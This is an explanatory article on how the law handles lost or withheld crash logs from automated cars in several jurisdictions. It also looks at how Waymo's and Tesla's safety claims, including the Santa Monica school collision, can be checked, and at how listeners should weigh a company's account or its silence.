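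In the same webinar, the engineer Philip Koopman described a memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard that can hold data going back to the day of purchase. He recommended that nobody touch the computer and that the parties document a chain of custody for the card. In Ruth's case, such a card might replace the missing log. If it did, the third condition of Rule 37(e) would not be met, but she would rather have the evidence than a penalty for the loss of the log.

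Her lawyer should therefore write to the manufacturer, the owner and the insurer within days. The letter should identify the car and the time of the crash, and ask for the control log, event data recorder (EDR), video, sensor data, server uploads and software version. If it asks only for "crash data", the recipients could argue about what that covered. She may also need a court order, because the letter doesn't physically protect the evidence and an insurer outside the lawsuit may have no duty to keep the wreck.

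A retention law may not help her either. California's rule on keeping sensor data, described earlier, applies to collisions in autonomous mode, so a manufacturer that says the owner was driving could also say it had no duty to keep the data that would prove otherwise.

### European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires.

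The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If Ruth's crash happens in 2028, the old rules will apply to a car first supplied in November 2026 and the new ones to a car first supplied in January 2027. If an older car runs software released in 2027, Ruth could argue that the new rules cover the software even though they don't cover the car, since software is itself a product, but the directive doesn't expressly settle this. The new rules can also cover robotaxis that a company builds and runs but doesn't sell, because "putting into service" includes a product's first commercial use.

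To get evidence, Ruth must first sue and present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must then require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help if the log were in a proprietary format. The manufacturer can ask for evidence from Ruth too, such as her dashcam video.

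Ruth still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive gives her several presumptions. If the manufacturer has the log and fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. This presumption doesn't require proof of a motive, unlike an adverse inference under Rule 37(e). The manufacturer can try to rebut it with other evidence.

A lost log is less straightforward. The manufacturer could argue that it cannot disclose something it no longer has. Ruth might answer that the log existed when she asked for it, but she can't say that if the car overwrote it within a week of the crash, before she asked. National courts will have to decide how far the presumption extends.

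The presumption also doesn't settle who was driving, because it covers only the defect. The manufacturer could still say that the owner had taken over, so any defect in its software did no harm. Another presumption may help Ruth here: once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Hitting the car in front is typical of software that fails to brake. If a presumed defect is enough to trigger this rule, the manufacturer, rather than Ruth, would need the missing log, because it would have to prove that the owner had taken over.

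In technically complex cases, if Ruth faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its role in the crash despite disclosure, the court must also presume whichever of these she has shown to be "likely". The directive doesn't define that word. If it means more than 50%, the presumption adds little to the ordinary standard in many countries. A lower threshold could help her with the judge who was 45% sure.

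A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules intended to protect against the kind of harm the person suffered. If a car breaks the law by not recording the handover, the manufacturer would have a good argument that this presumption doesn't apply, because a control log is used to explain crashes, not to prevent them.

If both the software and the owner contributed to the crash, the manufacturer would still have to pay Ruth in full and then try to recover a share from others. In the Florida case, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages.

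Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and not all are on time. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government hadn't sent a bill to parliament. Individuals generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until parliament acts, an Austrian in Ruth's position might therefore have to rely on the old law, interpreted as far as possible in line with the new directive.

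### Germany

Germany also has a specific law on control logs, section 63a of its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). It requires a car like the one that hit Ruth to store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault.

The car's registered keeper, usually the owner, rather than the manufacturer, must arrange for Ruth to receive the data if she needs it for a claim arising from the crash. If she sues the manufacturer, it can get the data on the same basis. The authorities that penalise traffic offences can also request it.

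A private keeper may not know how to extract the log. ADAC, the German motorists' club, complained in an undated paper, *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen*, that nobody had settled where the data should be stored or how people entitled to it would get access. The keeper may also not want to find the log, since it could show that he was driving.

The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash that injured someone or damaged property. Under the EU directive, Ruth has three years to sue the manufacturer from when she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the responsible company. If she learns of the defect a year after the crash, the data could lawfully be deleted a year before her deadline.

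Section 63a doesn't specify who wins if the log is missing. But Ruth may not need the log, because section 7 of the same Act makes the keeper liable for injuries from the operation of the car, generally without proof of fault. She can recover from the keeper and his insurer, up to a statutory limit, whoever was driving. The missing log is then mainly a problem for the insurer if it seeks reimbursement from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer destroyed the log to keep it from the insurer, a German court can hold that against the manufacturer.

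For driverless cars, section 1g requires much more data, including speed, acceleration, software status and commands sent from outside the car. The keeper must save these data after crashes, near misses and some other events, and injured people can demand information from the data for their claims. A robotaxi's keeper will normally be the company that runs it, so a company that blames a remote operator's command would have to supply the record of that command.

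### United Kingdom

Section 24 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence for a regulated company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to fail to provide safety information that the law requires. Anyone who destroys, suppresses or alters required information to prevent accurate disclosure also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company accused of giving false information or failing to provide required information has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. Section 25 creates an aggravated offence for some cases involving death or serious injury.

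Companies owe these duties to the government, not to Ruth. Prosecutors could charge a company with destroying her log, but a conviction wouldn't by itself prove that the software was driving. The Act also provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents. Like air accident investigators, they are supposed to find out what went wrong and prevent a repeat, not decide who should pay.

Much of this is still to come. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* plans to implement the Act in 2027, and the section 24 offences appear to be waiting for that. Two other parts are already in force:

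- Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered driving software and the data stored with it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. It could apply to a stranger who wipes a log, but a manufacturer may have lawful authority to alter its own software.
- Since 15 May 2026, most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services have applied, including those on collecting and sharing information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

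Ruth's compensation would depend mainly on an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If a vehicle that the government recognises as self-driving causes a crash while driving itself, the car's insurer must compensate the victim without proof of negligence. If the owner was driving, the same insurer would normally pay if he was negligent, which is usually easy to show when a car hits another from behind. Ruth would have a strong claim either way. The insurer could then pursue the manufacturer, but would need the log to do so.

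If she did sue the manufacturer, an English court could order disclosure, in some cases before the lawsuit began. English judges can also draw adverse inferences when a party fails to produce evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. When the goldsmith failed to produce them, the court told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. A judge would be less likely to apply that reasoning to a log that a computer overwrote automatically.

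### China and the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Three days later, Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. According to the timeline, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with a Level 2 driver-assistance system on when it approached roadworks. The system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier one to three seconds after that, at roughly 97 km/h.

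Unlike in Ruth's case, the log existed, and Xiaomi said it had given the data to the police. But the public first learned what the log contained from Xiaomi, whose own system was in question.

In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving" and restricted the testing of unfinished software on customers. In September it published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. The restrictions on advertising and testing may prevent crashes, but they don't give victims a right to the data. China's new recorder standard covers automated driving, but the SU7 had driver assistance.

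In a civil case, Ruth could use the general evidence rules of China's Supreme People's Court. If the manufacturer controls the log and refuses to produce it without good reason, the court may accept her claim that its contents are unfavourable to the manufacturer. As in the EU, this rule helps more against a company that withholds a log than against one that has lost it.

### Who bears the risk?

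The table assumes that Ruth's car and the one that hit her are new enough for the latest rules, and that the British Act is fully in force.

| Legal system | The manufacturer has the log but withholds it | The manufacturer carelessly lost the log |
|---|---|---|
| US federal court | A judge can order disclosure and penalise a refusal | No adverse inference; possibly a smaller remedy |
| EU directive | The court presumes a defect, which the manufacturer can rebut | Uncertain; the presumption for complex cases may help |
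| Germany | As under the EU directive; Ruth can also claim from the keeper | Ruth can still claim from the keeper |
| United Kingdom | A court can order disclosure; withholding required safety data from the government is an offence | Ruth can probably still claim from the car's insurer |
| China | The court may accept Ruth's claim about what the log contains | Uncertain; Ruth may have to rely on other evidence |

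Ruth bears the most risk in the United States, where a manufacturer that carelessly loses records faces few consequences and the owner's insurance may not cover her injuries. Germany and Britain protect her mainly by giving her someone to claim from, whether a person or the software was driving. But if the insurer pays her and decides that pursuing the manufacturer isn't worth the expense, no judge will consider the missing log, and it may never become clear whether the software failed.

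### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Privacy is one of the three main reasons companies object to keeping and disclosing more data. The concern is real, because even Germany's short control log shows where a car was and when, and video also captures passengers and bystanders who have nothing to do with the claim. Germany limits what the log contains, who may use it and how long it is kept. These limits protect drivers, but evidence can be lost when the retention period is short, as Ruth's deadline shows.

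Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse disclosure altogether, because courts in the United States and the EU can let lawyers and experts examine a log while keeping it from competitors. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), its comments on the bill, Germany's national chamber of commerce (DIHK) called more broadly for procedural fairness in the disclosure rules. A plausible claim can be enough to force a company to disclose its records, and a company with a good defence may settle to avoid that. The requirement that disclosure be necessary and proportionate should stop the worst abuses, if judges understand the data well enough to apply it.

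Cost also influenced the American rule. According to the committee note, companies had been spending too much on preserving data because they feared severe sanctions. Taft reports that the earlier draft drew 2,345 written comments. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, pointed to the financial burden on manufacturers, particularly component makers, in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

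Cost is a strong objection to keeping raw sensor data but a weak one to keeping the log that Ruth needs, because a manufacturer could store the time and place of each handover for years at negligible cost.

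## Can a company prove that its car did better than a person would have?

A company that claims a human driver would have done worse is comparing the real crash with a hypothetical one, whose outcome it has to calculate or estimate.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, then turned left and drove up 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

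This sequence comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that uses video from the car and from a school security camera. It puts the car's speed before braking at 17 mph but doesn't give the speed at impact.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model". An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if Waymo is right, its software may have spared her a serious injury.

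Neither federal investigation has tested that claim in public. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause in its March report, and its investigation was still open in September. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the other investigation, NHTSA asks whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It also requested the car's video and any simulations of the crash. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the agency's questions but omits the company's answers.

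### Waymo's imaginary driver

Waymo's statement didn't name the model. A June news story, *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), reports that the company relied on its previous model, which was probably NIEON. The name is short for "non-impaired" with "eyes on the conflict", meaning a driver who is sober and looking at the danger.

NIEON uses how surprising the situation is to estimate when such a driver would respond. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of similar models, the driver then brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that Waymo also simulates the driver swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best of the three results.

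This is a demanding standard in some ways, because real drivers have to choose between braking and swerving without knowing which will work, and none of them watch the road all the time. In simulations of real fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. But Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, acknowledge that the model makes simplifying assumptions and that some scenarios require expert judgement.

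Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced two peer-reviewed papers on how to compare its software with human drivers. The reviewers could assess the method, but not the inputs Waymo would choose for a crash more than three years later. Waymo has not published those inputs, which include when the girl became visible and how quickly the hypothetical driver responded.

### How reaction time changes the impact

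The result depends on the assumed driver. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v0 when a child appears at distance d. If the driver takes time t to react, the car covers v0·t before braking, which leaves a distance of d − v0·t in which to brake.

If the car then slows at a constant rate a, reaching impact speed v takes (v0 − v)/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is (v0 + v)/2, so it covers (v0² − v²)/2a. Setting that equal to the available braking distance and rearranging gives:

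v² = v0² − 2a(d − v0·t)

If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops in time. If v0·t is greater than d, the car hits the child before the driver brakes.

In a hypothetical case, a car is going 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, when a child appears 5 metres ahead. The car's brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the car travels 1.5 metres before braking and hits the child at about 7 mph. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, it travels 3.8 metres before braking and hits the child at about 14 mph. A driver who takes 0.7 seconds or more to react hits the child at the full 17 mph.

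These results resemble Waymo's, but they depend on a made-up distance of 5 metres. The same equation works for Waymo's own speeds without the distance, because d cancels out when comparing two impacts. If the software and the human both brake at 7 metres per second every second, the gap between 6 mph and 14 mph corresponds to a 0.3-second difference in reaction time. Waymo's claim that its software reacted that much faster than a person is quite plausible, but outsiders would need the video and the model's inputs to check such a small difference.

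### Would a careful driver have been going slower?

Waymo's comparison assumes that the human driver was also going 17 mph when the girl appeared. The next table varies that speed and keeps the invented distance of 5 metres.

| Speed when the child appears | Impact with a 0.2-second reaction | Impact with a 0.5-second reaction | Impact with a 1-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 7 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
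| 15 mph | The car stops in time | 10 mph | 15 mph |
| 10 mph | The car stops in time | The car stops in time | 8 mph |

A person driving at 10 mph who takes half a second to react avoids the child, but software that reacts in 0.2 seconds at 17 mph hits the child. Even a person who takes a full second at 10 mph hits the child only slightly harder than the software does. In Santa Monica, a slower car might also have missed the girl because she had almost cleared its path. She was running from the car's left, and it hit her near its right headlight.

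Philip Koopman, the engineer who described the memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that NIEON measures the reaction to a visible child but not whether the driver should already have slowed down. A child stepping out between cars at school drop-off is a predictable danger. Koopman also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

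The location supports his argument. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. At 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in less than two seconds, and neither Waymo's statement nor the NTSB's report gives the car's speed in the slower zone. But the car was 8 mph under the limit at the crash site, and many people would have been driving faster. Waymo's car may well have done better than an average driver, but the company compared it with an attentive one, who might have slowed down for the queue of parents' cars.

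In June 2026 Waymo introduced a model that could address this, called ReD (short for Reference Driver) and developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). ReD can simulate a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids it before an emergency begins, whereas NIEON focuses on when a driver reacts. Waymo did not apply ReD to the Santa Monica crash in its announcement. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders could run it on the crash if they had the data. The preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that Waymo employed four of its authors and funded part of the university's work, which is another reason to let outsiders run the model.

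Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video. It would show what the girl was doing before she emerged and how chaotic the street looked. Until then, the public evidence supports a narrow version of Waymo's claim, that a person driving at the same speed who began to react at the same moment would probably have hit her harder.

### How to compare a fleet with human drivers

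A company can compare its whole fleet with real drivers instead of an imaginary one, because people crash often enough to provide a benchmark. The basic measure is crashes per mile. But both counts have to cover the same kinds of crash, on similar roads, and be made in the same way.

The crash rate for human drivers depends on whether a benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the rate per driver is the fair comparison. For human drivers in the United States in 2022, Waymo gives 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

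Place matters even more, because busy city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, and freeways differ from both. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, whereas a robotaxi company has to report even an alleged injury. Waymo's page cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It counts any crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of who was at fault.

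To build the human benchmark, Waymo takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and divides by the miles people drove. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Finally, it raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

Correcting for injury crashes that police miss helps Waymo, but not by much. If police miss 32% of them, the correction multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, and that comparison doesn't use the correction.

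The airbag figure also suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference. Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so there are fewer people in them to hurt, but a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Waymo lacks the data to adjust its comparison for the time of day, and its benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. A comparison with all drivers shows what happens when Waymo replaces typical driving, but not how it compares with a sober person in a new car. Waymo cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, which compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent car models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, so newer cars do not seem to account for its advantage.

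Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it doesn't think it has driven enough miles. Human drivers in the areas that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles, so one or two crashes more or fewer would greatly change the percentage difference between Waymo and human drivers.

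### What IIHS found

IIHS used a different method to reach its figure of 68% fewer crashes. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't really crashes, didn't happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable narrative, which left 736.

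Next the three researchers read the company's narrative of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged that people would probably or possibly have reported 159 of the crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06. The result depends heavily on which of Waymo's crashes count, as a calculation from the study's data shows:

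| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the researchers were confident a person would report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Those and the "maybe" cases, as in the study | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Every crash in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

The last row shows the mistake people make when they compare a company's federal reports directly with police data. That comparison would count a scratched bumper for Waymo but not for anyone else. Deciding which crashes to leave out is subjective, but the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 crashes for Waymo's rate to match the human one, which is very unlikely. The federal data also recorded police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers considered reportable and only 16% of those they didn't.

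The study's results are less certain for particular places and groups of people. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that was based on two Waymo crashes. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, which is too few to show whether Waymo's cars were safer for people like the girl in Santa Monica. Three involved cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate. Waymo's larger and more recent dataset has 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at its benchmark rate.

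The choice of area can greatly change the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS benchmark of 1.27 used by Teoh and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives more weight to the city streets its cars use. Both comparisons still favor Waymo, with 90% fewer injury crashes in its own analysis and 76% fewer in the IIHS data.

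IIHS criticized the federal data it had to use. Nearly all the narratives contained redactions, companies described damage vaguely, and the entries on who was driving were unclear. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, by place and by whether anyone was supervising the car. Reading every narrative by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. The institute's president, David Harkey, said in a press release that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

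### Tesla's figures

Tesla's best-known comparison is about driver assistance, not robotaxis. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) reports the company's figures for the third quarter of 2025 as one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use and about one every 963,000 miles without it.

A person still supervises Autopilot, so the first figure measures the software and the person together. The two groups of miles may also come from different roads. Suppose drivers crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million in cities, with or without Autopilot. If 90% of the Autopilot miles but only 30% of the other miles are on highways, there will be 1.3 crashes per million miles with Autopilot and 3.1 without it. Autopilot will seem to prevent 58% of crashes even though it prevents none. Tesla's gap is larger, and Autopilot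 may help, but the totals can't show by how much.

The earlier estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crash nearly four times as often as people has the opposite bias because it includes very minor bumps. It uses Tesla's figure for human drivers of one minor collision per 229,000 miles. Gioino also uses a benchmark of one crash per 500,000 miles and concludes that the robotaxis crash about eight times as often. That benchmark is close to the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, so it probably counts crashes when it should count crashed vehicles.

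IIHS found that people would have reported 22% of other companies' crashes. As a rough correction, applying that share to the 14 crashes behind the estimate for Tesla gives about three, which is about as many as human drivers in Austin would have had in the same 800,000 miles. With numbers this small, Tesla's robotaxis could be much safer than people or a few times as dangerous. Some of the robotaxis also had a safety monitor on board, who may have prevented crashes.

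Comparing Tesla with Waymo is more informative, since both report under the same federal order. Tesla's 14 crashes come to 17.5 per million miles, more than twice the 7.4 for driverless Waymos in the IIHS sample. IIHS excluded parking-lot and some other incidents from Waymo's total, and Tesla's mileage is an estimate, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, this comparison is better evidence of a problem at Tesla than the claim that its cars are four times worse than human drivers.

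### Which figures can outsiders reproduce?

| Claim | What outsiders can use | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive human would have hit the girl at 14 mph | Published descriptions of Waymo's method | The video and the model's inputs |
| Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo's list of crashes, its miles by area and its benchmark data | An independent count of the miles |
| Waymo has 68% fewer crashes, according to IIHS | Federal crash reports, state police data and Waymo's miles | The redacted parts of the narratives, and an independent count of the miles |
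| Teslas using Autopilot crash once every 6.36 million miles | Tesla's totals | The crashes and miles behind them |
| Tesla's robotaxis crash once every 57,000 miles | Tesla's federal crash reports | The exact mileage |

Waymo's fleet figures are the easiest to reproduce because anyone can download the data. Reproducing them doesn't verify the data, and even the IIHS study depends on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. But to erase its advantage over human drivers, Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold or hidden more than 800 injury crashes that the people involved knew about. Waymo has therefore come close to proving that its fleet injures people less often than human drivers do on similar streets.

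### What an average can hide

A fleet can be much safer than people overall and still be dangerous in one situation. Suppose a robotaxi has Waymo's injury crash rate almost everywhere, but near schools at drop-off time it is ten times as dangerous as a human driver. If one mile in a thousand is driven under those conditions, its overall rate rises from 0.67 to about 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. The company could still truthfully advertise 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

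School buses may be a real example. Koopman suggests that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than people at stopping for them, though he doesn't show the calculation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations. A car that illegally passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate, so the 82% figure can't show whether Waymo has this fault.

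In 2022, Kusano and colleagues tested Waymo's software separately on different kinds of conflict so that a good overall result would not hide a bad result on one kind. The same reasoning applies to Santa Monica, where investigators need to know how the car approached that school on that morning.

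## What makes people believe or reject a company's account?

Most people who hear a company's account of a crash will never see the company's logs, so they have to decide how far to trust the account. Probability theory shows how far a reasonable listener should believe it. Economists and psychologists have run experiments on how people treat this kind of information in practice, and pollsters have asked the public about self-driving cars in general.

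### How much is a company's word worth?

Suppose a car crashes and the company says a person was driving. Before hearing this, a listener thought a person and the software were equally likely to have been driving. If the company always says a person was driving when that is true, the listener's conclusion depends on how often the company would say the same thing when the software was driving.

In a hypothetical set of 200 crashes, a person was driving in 100 and the software in the other 100. The company always says a person was driving when that is true. If it also says so in 10% of the software crashes, it makes the claim 110 times and is right 100 times, so a listener should be 91% sure that a person was driving. If it says so in 50% of the software crashes, it is right 100 times out of 150, and the listener should be only 67% sure.

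Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the result for any starting belief. If p is the starting probability that a person was driving, and f is the share of false cases in which the company would still make the claim, the new probability is:

p / (p + f(1 − p))

Even a company that would lie half the time gives the listener some information. Its account is uninformative only if f is 100%, because the company would then blame a person whatever had happened.

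An independent record is much stronger evidence than the company's word. Suppose a record always confirms a true claim and wrongly confirms a false one 1% of the time. If it confirms the company's claim, a listener who thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true can raise that to 99%, even while ignoring what the company says.

| Belief before any evidence | After the company's claim, if f is 10% | After the company's claim, if f is 50% | After the independent record alone |
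|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 33% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 99% |
| 80% | 98% | 89% | Over 99% |

Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same statement and disagree, because they started with different beliefs or have different opinions of the company. They will disagree much less once they have seen a good independent record.

The record has to be independent of the company, though. Suppose the company would make the false claim 10% of the time and would alter its own log to match in half of those cases. The claim and the log together would then raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 50% to 95%. If the log were independent and wrong only 1% of the time, that confidence would rise to 99.9%. A tamper-evident log reduces the risk that the company will alter it undetected.

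### A Waymo on a golf course

Nobody knows the value of f for any robotaxi company, because companies may have made false claims that outsiders haven't discovered. But a listener can estimate f for a particular claim by asking how easily someone could expose it if it were false.

In September 2025, a video on X showed a Waymo driving across a golf course. The person who posted it wrote that the car had "nearly hit several golfers". According to Carscoops, Waymo replied that a person had been driving the car, which was there to prepare for an event at the course, but gave no further details. Tereszcuk (2025) cited Waymo's statement in *Fact Check* and concluded that a person had been driving.

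A fact-check that cites Waymo adds little evidence to Waymo's own reply, because it isn't a second source. There is still good reason to believe the reply. The golf course would know whether it was hosting an event and expecting a car, so one phone call could have exposed a false story. If that risk brings f down to 2%, a reader who was 50% sure beforehand should now be 98% sure. Waymo's account of the Echo Park crash is harder to check, because no resident could know whether the test driver had pressed the accelerator.

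### Why silence can be bad news

When a company says nothing about a crash, or describes a video without releasing it, a listener might reasonably treat that as a bad sign. Two economists have explained why.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines someone selling a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as they like but may not lie. If they say "there are at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If they say nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. The seller can therefore do no better than to reveal the true number.

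Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

The same reasoning can apply to crash videos. Suppose every company has a video of its crash, and the software's performance in each video can be graded from 1 (terrible) to 4 (faultless), with all four grades equally common. Each company wants the public to think as highly of its software as possible.

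| Companies still silent | What the public should assume about a silent company | Who now gains by releasing the video |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5, the average | Grades 3 and 4 |
| Grades 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Grade 2 |
| Grade 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Only the companies with the worst videos stay silent, so people can infer that a silent company's video is bad. Economists call this "unraveling". If it worked perfectly, a law against lying would be enough, without one that forces companies to disclose.

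### When silence is innocent

The argument holds only if companies cannot lie in what they disclose, outsiders can check it cheaply, and disclosure costs the company almost nothing. The public must also know that the company has the evidence and draw the right conclusion from its silence. Milgrom acknowledges how demanding these conditions are. In his model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

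The public often doesn't know whether crash evidence exists. An event data recorder may save nothing after a car hits a pedestrian, and Tesla said for years that it did not have the Key Largo crash file. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unraveling, in which senders disclose even bad evidence because listeners would assume the worst of silence, fails when listeners don't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none.

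To see why, suppose half the companies in the example have no video. Their software is average, so the public should give them a grade of 2.5. Companies with grade 1 and 2 videos can hide among them. The silent companies then average about 2.2, so a company with a grade 2 video gains by keeping quiet. A third of the silent companies are hiding a bad video, but the public can't tell which ones.

In *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, Rappoport (2025) finds that listeners should become more sceptical when they come to expect the sender to have more evidence. By that reasoning, a robotaxi company that says it has no video should meet more suspicion than the owner of a 15-year-old car who says the same, because people know robotaxis carry many cameras.

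A company may also have a good reason not to release evidence that would help it. Waymo's video from Santa Monica shows a car hitting a nine-year-old girl, and federal investigators were still working on the case. The fact that the video isn't public is at most weak evidence against Waymo.

Tesla's redacted robotaxi narratives show even more clearly why readers shouldn't infer too much from a company's silence. Tesla hid all 17 narratives, including eight in which another road user had hit the Tesla, whereas Grossman's seller would have published the favourable ones and hidden the rest. Anyone who took each redaction as proof that the software was at fault would have been wrong about roughly half of them. The redactions are evidence that Tesla had a blanket policy of secrecy, but they reveal very little about any one crash.

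### Are people suspicious enough of silence?

In experiments, people tend to be too trusting when someone withholds information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player decided whether to reveal private information to another. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when the sender revealed nothing, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses.

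Senders who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more, and on average the senders' expectations were accurate. So the unraveling failed because withholding benefited the senders. A company that withholds a bad video may be making a similar calculation about the public.

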